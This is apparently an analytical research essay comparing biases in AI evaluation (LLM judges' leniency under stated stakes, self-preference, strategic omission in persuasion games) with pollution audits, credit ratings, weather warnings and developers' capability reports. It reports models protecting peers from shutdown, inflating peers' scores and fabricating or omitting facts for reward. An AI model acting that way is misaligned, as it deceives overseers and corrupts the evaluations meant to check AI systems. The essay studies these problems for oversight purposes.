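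A judge can become more lenient without its verdicts becoming much less informative. Suppose half of the HarmBench answers are good and half are subtly harmful. After the note about retraining, Qwen flagged fewer of the harmful answers (32.7% instead of 38.7%) but also fewer of the good ones (7.3% instead of 10%), so the average information in a verdict fell only from 0.085 to 0.078 bits. In DeepSeek-R1's largest shift, the share of good answers flagged barely fell, from 9.4% to 8.1%, and the information dropped by about half, from 0.063 to 0.033 bits.

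### Why a promise of deployment made judges softer

Gupta and colleagues expected the note about deployment to make judges stricter. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a tendency to avoid conflict, perhaps acquired when developers train models to please people. But a "safe" verdict helps the judged model in all three versions, by sparing it retraining, sparing it shutdown or earning it deployment, so a judge that favoured that model would be lenient in each. Such favouritism is plausible, since models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* protected other models from shutdown without being told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that this included inflating the scores of underperforming peers.

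A simpler explanation is that any extra text about a safety programme changes the verdicts. The experiment can't rule this out, because it has no version with a neutral note of similar length. It also has no version in which an "unsafe" verdict would help the judged model, so it can't distinguish favouritism from a general reluctance to give bad marks.

Two details count against some of these explanations. If judges were weighing the consequences, shutdown should have moved them most, but all three moved less for shutdown than for retraining. And on MT-Bench, where a refusal is merely unhelpful, judges became harsher on refusals in all nine comparisons, which doesn't fit a general reluctance to give bad marks. (DeepSeek-R1's three comparisons there cover only about ten answers each.)

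Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for keywords related to the stakes and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't expose this bias. They may be right, but their keywords included everyday words such as "production" and "consequence". It is odd that none of these appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so the search may have been faulty.

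The experiment is also quite different from a capability evaluation. The judges rated text for harmfulness and didn't have to decide whether a model could carry out an attack. And a note in a prompt is not the same as a lasting interest, such as an outside evaluator's dependence on a developer's goodwill.

### When leniency makes a model look dangerous

A judge that is lenient about harmful text makes a model look safer than it is, but leniency in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is, because the judge gives credit for failed attempts.

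In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of leniency in judges that were told nothing about stakes. They compared 27 models' verdicts with human labels on 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out computer tasks. Across all judges, three failed runs were accepted for every successful run rejected. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, but only 69.7% on 284 especially hard cases. Judges relied heavily on the agent's own account, so they often accepted failed runs when the agent claimed success. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%.

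Errors this large could matter a great deal in a capability report. Suppose a model's true success rate on hazardous tasks is 10%. With the error rates from this experiment, the measured rate would be about 19% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and about 58% with Qwen3-VL-30B, the most lenient judge. Adding judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three gained only about a point over the best single judge.

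Sun and colleagues also found that running the same judge twice on the same recording, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Most of these changes cancel out in an average, but with 150 answers they could easily leave a net difference of two points. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with randomness, so some of its smaller shifts in the stakes experiment may be noise.

An evaluator can influence the result by choosing the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, which were 96.5% accurate on average. On borderline answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash was always lenient, while some other models never were. Two set-ups that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 36.5% of ambiguous items. An evaluator who wanted a particular result could pick a judge that tended to give it and truthfully describe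 that judge as highly accurate.

Telling a judge to be strict or lenient affects good judges less than weak ones, at least when answers are clearly right or wrong. In *SLMJury* (2026), such instructions reduced the accuracy of two weak judges by 10–12%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08% across six sets of instructions.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a judge inside a real dangerous-capability evaluation. It assessed 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks, and compared its model judge with three experts on a sample of the results. The judge tended to give higher scores than the experts, whether a high score meant more danger or less. On a 100-point scale, it scored the models' resistance to misuse 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and the harmfulness of their output 18.4 points higher.

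Subtracting the average gap wouldn't fully correct the scores, because the judge also ranked cases differently from the experts. The rank correlation was 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmfulness, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk, but applying a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2 requires an absolute judgement. Their experiment also gave the judge no stake in the outcome, so it can't show how an incentive would change a capability score.

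### Judges that prefer their own answers

Training can give a model acting as a judge a bias that persists beyond a single prompt. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Showing or hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer changed this bias by only about 8%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seems to contradict this. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that different models had chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels showing which model had made each selection, the judges did not favour their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

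Both results make sense if judges score text in their own style higher and also respond to labels. Hiding authorship would then remove the effect of the labels but not the preference for a familiar style, so it would help less when a developer's model grades its own family's output than when a human grader would otherwise know the client. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges favoured their own model family.

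A developer's own model may also favour the company. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their developers. A second judge from a different developer would be an easy check on either kind of favouritism, although Sun and colleagues' results suggest it might share the first judge's general leniency.

### Advisers with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the role of the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models had to report a number between 0 and 1 and had a stated bias towards higher numbers. Some instructions were neutral, some told the model to maximise its payoff and some stressed honesty. The full study collected 39,569 messages from eight models.

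The table compares how much information the messages contain with the most that any equilibrium allows, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure). The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
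| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

People also reveal more than the theory predicts, but these models revealed nearly everything. The models usually reported the true number plus their bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. With a bias of 0.12, even a reader who took the messages at face value would have an average squared error of about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

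Some of the models could have been more strategic. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20–64%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama almost never did. When the researchers instead gave an interval count that no equilibrium could have, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a true equilibrium interval in 9–35% of its messages, while every other model did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been following the hint without working out the equilibrium.

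The models' openness is less reassuring than it looks, because vagueness would not have helped them. The researchers scored each message with a statistical reader that had already learned the sender's habits and subtracted any regular exaggeration. With this reader and a sender bias of 0.12, the sender's loss is 0.014 if it tells the truth and 0.050 if it uses the vaguer equilibrium strategy. The experiment doesn't show what the same models would do if a vague or false report got them a better result.

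### From fabrication to omission

Language models lied readily in a game where lying could increase their reward. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender was given 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver could check, and was instructed to persuade the receiver. Each claim reduced the sender's payoff, and the receiver could make only a few checks. If a fully reliable check exposed a lie, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

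To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues ran the game under two other sets of rules with one pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts but left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking, less accurate with partial checking and least accurate with none. With weaker checking, the receiver was also more suspicious of true claims and more pessimistic about whatever the sender had left out.

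In theory a reader can treat silence as bad news, but in the standard version of this game each claim lowers the sender's payoff, so a sender may have an innocent reason to leave something out. The models also omitted more when they had more to report. Grok left out 8% of the information, weighted by its importance to the sender, when there were 12 facts and 50% when there were 24. GPT-4.1-mini left out 52% and 60%, respectively, but made no false claims in either version, so a reader who checked only the claims in its reports would have found nothing dishonest.

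Suspicion also leads to rejecting true information. In the main tournament, GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected true claims that made up about 22% of the information, weighted by importance, compared with 12–14% for Grok. A regulator who distrusted all reports because some were unreliable would likewise miss accurate warnings.

The ranking of the three sets of rules is based on a single pair of models. The version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, so some of the extra fabrication may have come from that change rather than the lack of checks.

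## Field evidence from audits, ratings and public warnings

In Mahmud and colleagues' game, a language model largely stopped inventing facts once the receiver could see the truth about every claim. Checking seems to have had a similar effect on professional auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment is closer to real evaluation work than the laboratory games because the auditors depended on their clients for business and the regulator could use the audit reports to close a plant.

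### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollutants and sends the results to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The rules included safeguards. For example, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

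The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them in a treatment group, for which the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
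- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings under both systems.

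Under the old system, auditors put 93% of plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Reported pollution was too low by 0.30 standard deviations on average, but a regulator couldn't fix the reports by adding that amount to each one. About 73% of the reported particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have written down a safe-looking number for very dirty plants and for some very clean ones, so the reports did little to help a regulator tell them apart.

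The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The figures that follow assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. In the control group, a reading that showed compliance had a 34% chance of being false, not far below the 44% chance of a violation without an audit. In the treatment group, a reading that showed compliance lowered the chance of a violation from nearly 39% to 8%. Measured in the same way as for the AI reports earlier, a reading carried about 0.21 bits of information in the control group and 0.69 in the treatment group.

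Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group, though capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduces the difference to 0.14. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern matches how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for pollution slightly above the limit, but it usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to expect a severe penalty.

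### The same auditors under both systems

Auditors reported fewer readings as compliant under the new scheme, and a shift to more honest auditors can't explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant that had hired it directly, compared with a gap of 15 points across all firms.

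A stricter version of this test makes the comparison within firms, checking each firm's readings against back-checks of the same plants. The estimated improvement then falls from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations, and an effect of that size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that the auditors' honesty depended heavily on who hired and checked them. If so, a reader who knows an evaluator's error rate under one contract can't assume it will be the same under another.

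The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treatment plant received all four. The sample was too small to test them separately. Some of the changes might do little on their own. If plants still choose their own auditors, a flat fee from a central pool won't stop them from picking lenient ones, and an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the fee without taking the readings.

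The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Back-checks may have had one too. In the final season, firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there as well. Higher pay alone is a less likely explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 higher.

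### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default. The largest agencies charge the borrowers they rate, which creates the same conflict as in Gujarat. Researchers can't easily assign agencies to borrowers at random, so they look for cases in which the agency's incentive changes and little else does.

One such change came in July 1974, when Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so that general changes in bond quality wouldn't affect the result. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards. They rose by about 20% of a rating category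 on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the fees affected the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings became less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. In 2005, Disney took out a loan on which a downgrade from A+ to A would cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would cost up to $225,000 a year. An impartial agency would ignore this difference. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same borrowers over time and found that when a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, agencies were 26% less likely to make it in a given quarter, a drop of 0.67 percentage points. The effect was stronger for clients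 that were potentially more profitable to the agency.

The ratings lost information as a result. Among firms with the same rating, those for which a downgrade would be expensive were closer to default on a standard measure. S&P and Moody's had promised to protect the quality of their ratings in legal settlements over earlier inflated ratings, but the settlements had no visible effect on this behaviour. The banks that lent to the favoured firms partly corrected for the bias by charging them more. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and the investors who bought them corrected for the bias less than the banks did. The bias therefore did the most harm to readers who knew least about how the agencies produced the ratings. A legislator who reads only the published summary of an AI evaluation is probably in a similar position.

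Comparisons of how well issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies predict default are less consistent. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and worse at ranking firms by risk. But according to Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, S&P's ratings are stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Fitch, which charges issuers as S&P does, is less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. These studies compare companies that differ in skill and methods as well as in who pays them, so they are weaker evidence about incentives than the studies of S&P's switch and of the loans.

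A rating agency's work may improve when it faces a rival with different customers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to cover the same firm. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers also disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firms. More competition for the same customers can have the opposite effect. Herpfer and Maturana cite earlier work by Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings fell as Fitch, which also charges issuers, gained market share.

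### Customers who want bad news, and customers who don't

Investors don't always want accuracy either, because one who has bet against a company gains from a low rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students acted as analysts and rated two companies, using the output of a standard rating model. They gave higher ratings when they knew that an important client would profit if the company's value rose, and lower ratings when the client would profit if it fell. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to scrutinise the rating. This is some of the most direct evidence that a paying customer can push evaluators towards alarm as well as reassurance, although the participants were students, not professional analysts.

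Investors can also want inflated ratings. US life insurers have to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, so a generous rating saves them money. They increasingly use private ratings, which only the paying party sees, and by 2025 held $478 billion of bonds rated this way. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that these bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. The gap was equivalent to the private ratings being one notch too high overall, and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds. Insurers facing the largest increases in capital requirements under a reform proposed in 2017 turned to private ratings more than others did. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, also found inflated ratings when they compared bonds from the same issuer.

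When another study reported that private ratings systematically understate risk, the rating agency KBRA argued in *Private Credit* that the evidence didn't support such a broad conclusion. But if Drexler and Polacek are right, having the investor pay instead of the borrower doesn't protect a regulator when the investor also gains from a good rating. If a donor or government agency paid for AI evaluations, the developer would no longer control the fee, but the evaluator might then favor the findings the new payer wants.

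### Tornado warnings and their false alarms

Weather services have a reason to over-warn, since the public is likely to blame them more for a missed tornado than for a false alarm. On average, 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A warning can still be very informative, because a 25% chance of a tornado is far above the chance on an ordinary afternoon, but people may stop responding after so many false alarms.

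Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in US records from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false-alarm rates, controlling for factors such as how early the warnings came. When an area's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado there was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. This suggests a substantial loss of trust, but the data don't show whether individual residents ignored warnings because of earlier false alarms. Areas where tornadoes are harder to forecast might also be more dangerous in ways the statistics miss.

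The study also suggests that changing the threshold for a warning may not help. False alarms and late warnings affected casualties by about the same amount, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. Forecasters later raised the threshold, which led to fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a specialist who said their skill hadn't changed.

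### How much trust false alarms cost

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than casualty records can. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked several hundred students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily a computer advised students to salt, and showed some students the probability of freezing as well.

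The table shows the average expected cost per night of a student's decisions. This cost depends on the probability of freezing, not on whether the student was lucky. Lower costs mean better decisions.

| Computer advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
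| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only a temperature forecast also had an average cost of $1,084, so the most alarmist adviser was no help to students who saw only its advice. Following that advice every night would have cost $963, but the students didn't follow it closely enough to benefit.

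The loss of trust was moderate. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust in the forecasts was 2.3 with the most alarmist adviser and 2.4 with the one that used the best threshold. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that students were also less likely to follow the more alarmist adviser. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Raising it to 40% led to fewer false alarms but more missed frosts, and students followed the advice less.

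Giving students the probability worked better than reducing false alarms. It lowered their average cost at the 20% threshold from $1,050 to $991, almost halfway to the best possible result of $920, and made them more likely to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment with similar results. People were more willing to take an unusual precaution after seeing a probability than after a flat recommendation, because a recommendation that sounds certain loses credibility after a false alarm. Flat recommendations were better at keeping people to their usual action. Combining the two had most of the benefits of each, but explaining how the adviser arrived at its recommendations was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

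An AI evaluator could likewise publish a probability alongside a verdict such as "not crossed". But the probabilities in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment were honest, and the adviser had no stake in the decision. Stating probabilities should help most with alarms that come from caution or an unsuitable threshold, and less with alarms meant to mislead.

### How AI evaluation differs

The table compares the three fields with dangerous-capability evaluation.

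| | Evaluators | Can someone measure the truth again? | When errors show | Does the audited party control access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | 42 firms, later 34 | Yes, usually within weeks | Soon after a back-check | Partly, but the regulator can close a plant that submits no audit |
| Credit ratings | A few large agencies and some smaller ones | Not directly, but later defaults test the ratings | Often after years | Partly, since agencies rely on the borrower's information |
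| Weather warnings | Mainly one national service | Yes, by observing the weather | Within hours or days | No |
| AI capability reports | A few dozen organisations | Test scores yes, real-world danger mostly no | Late or never | Yes, before release |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of firms could do the same standard job. If only two or three outside teams can test a model for a particular biological threat, assigning them at random would give a developer less opportunity to shop around, but the same few teams would still do all the testing. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and this probably applies to AI. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but doubt this is enough without regulation, given the recent history of American finance.

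AI models are easier to check than factories in one respect, because an evaluator can rerun the same tests on an unchanged copy of a model, while pollution varies from day to day. But a back-check that repeats weak elicitation will probably produce the same low score. Capability tests are also only proxies, whereas the auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself.

It is also much harder to tell whether an alarm was correct in AI than in tornado forecasting. People soon learn whether a tornado occurred. If an alarm about an AI model leads to restrictions and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the restrictions may have worked. Readers could therefore lose trust in an evaluator whose warnings were correct. A false reassurance is more likely to be discovered, because users may find the dangerous ability after release.

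The biggest obstacle to copying the Gujarat scheme for AI may be evaluators' access to models. Although the regulator backed the experiment and the law required plants to submit audits, around 30% of plants submitted none in a given year. AI developers can often decide which version of a model an outside evaluator sees before release, and for how long. Changing how evaluators are paid or appointed would leave developers with that control unless the new rules also guaranteed access.

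## Developers' own reports compared with outside checks

AI developers rarely face anything like Gujarat's back-checks, but outsiders have sometimes drawn their own conclusions from the same evidence a developer had, or from better evidence. The difference between their conclusions and the developer's gives a rough idea of how misleading the developer's report was. It is much harder to tell whether the developer's interests caused the difference, partly because the outsiders can be wrong too.

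### High scores without an explanation

In 2025 an outside reviewer examined the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims. The reviewer's main complaint was that the companies published high scores and called the models safe without explaining how they got from the scores to that conclusion.

OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, which would cross its "High" threshold. Its o3 model did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold, and didn't explain why or what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reached a reassuring conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro and biology, but the six multiple-choice results it published had no human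 scores for comparison. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards against biological misuse but decided that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need them. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was the weaker model, which doesn't show that Sonnet was weak enough to go without those safeguards. The reviewer did accept that DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to fit its claim.

Developers' own tests also showed signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the next model, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt on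 such tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to allow ten.

The companies published too little for a systematic comparison, so the reviewer picked examples that looked bad. These examples show that a published score can be far too low, but they don't show that anyone wanted a low score. METR created RE-Bench and had more practice with it than Anthropic did, and DeepMind itself published the higher figure.

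Some readers defended the companies' high thresholds because the tests are short and self-contained and don't require a model to remember or learn anything over weeks. They argued that a model that passes might still be little use in a real weapons project. This is a fair reason to treat a pass as ambiguous rather than as proof of danger, but the companies were treating ambiguous results as reassuring. Another reader reported that Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown software flaws if someone elicited its abilities properly.

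### A benefit that failed a significance test

A statistical convention can also affect whether a result counts as reassuring. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group used the internet and could also use GPT-4 to answer questions about making and releasing a biological threat, while the other half had only the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, though it called the finding inconclusive.

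The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the experts' improvement in accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI hadn't corrected for measuring several outcomes. The correction is standard, because a researcher who tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. But it also makes a real effect easier to miss. If 25 people use a model, 25 don't, and the true benefit is half a standard deviation, an ordinary test would detect the benefit about 41% of the time, and a test corrected for ten outcomes only about 13% of the time. That makes the correction a strange choice for a study meant to give early warning, where a miss is probably worse than a false alarm. The choice was still defensible, though it made a reassuring result more likely, and a scientist with no stake in GPT-4 might have made it out of habit.

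Later trials of stronger models found a large benefit on computer-based tasks, but the benefit in laboratory work was still uncertain for models from mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices do practical laboratory work. About 5% of those with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, although the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

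### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, especially research on AI itself. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

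In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey questions and other unpublished material and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which would include someone who put the chance at 40%, and that isn't very low. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

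Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. METR found that one of them never answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

Following up only the unwelcome answers biases the count even if nobody puts pressure on anyone. Suppose 20 employees take a survey, the correct answer is yes for 5 of them, and a fifth of all answers are mistakes. The first count is 7, made up of 4 correct yeses and 3 mistaken ones. If the company goes back to those 7 employees and corrects the mistakes, the count falls to 4. It leaves out the employee who said no by mistake, because nobody contacts that person. The new count is closer to the true figure of 5 than the first was, but following up only the yes answers can never raise it.

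METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. Anthropic's reassurance seems to have been correct, but a board or regulator with only the report would have had little reason to believe it.

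Anthropic replied that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and published a second version of the review without that criticism. Anthropic had also been revising its report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk while METR reviewed it in March. Outside criticism therefore seems to have improved both documents at least a little.

Several features of the survey's design made low answers more likely, as one would expect from a company that wanted a low answer. But busy researchers who thought the answer was obvious might have written the same survey. METR saw no sign that staff came under strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it read only summaries of them. Anthropic also disclosed in the model's system card that five people had first answered differently, which a company determined to hide the disagreement wouldn't have done.

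### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also warned in that review that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. By August this had become the main question. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.)

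In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

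In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

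The wording made the tiny difference between 1.97 and 2 look like the difference between safe and unsafe. Suppose the central estimate was 1.9, with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 37%, or somewhat less if the estimate was probably too high. A board that read "not yet" would not know the chance was that large. If it had known, it might have wanted to tighten security at once.

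Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was partly about a separate METR assessment inside the company. Anthropic had redacted from that assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

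Of the reassuring reports here, this one gives the most reason to suspect a motive. Its writers had access to a more worrying internal estimate, so ignorance can't explain the public wording. Secrecy may explain some of it, but Anthropic could have published a range, or admitted that the acceleration might already have passed 2, without revealing what caused it.

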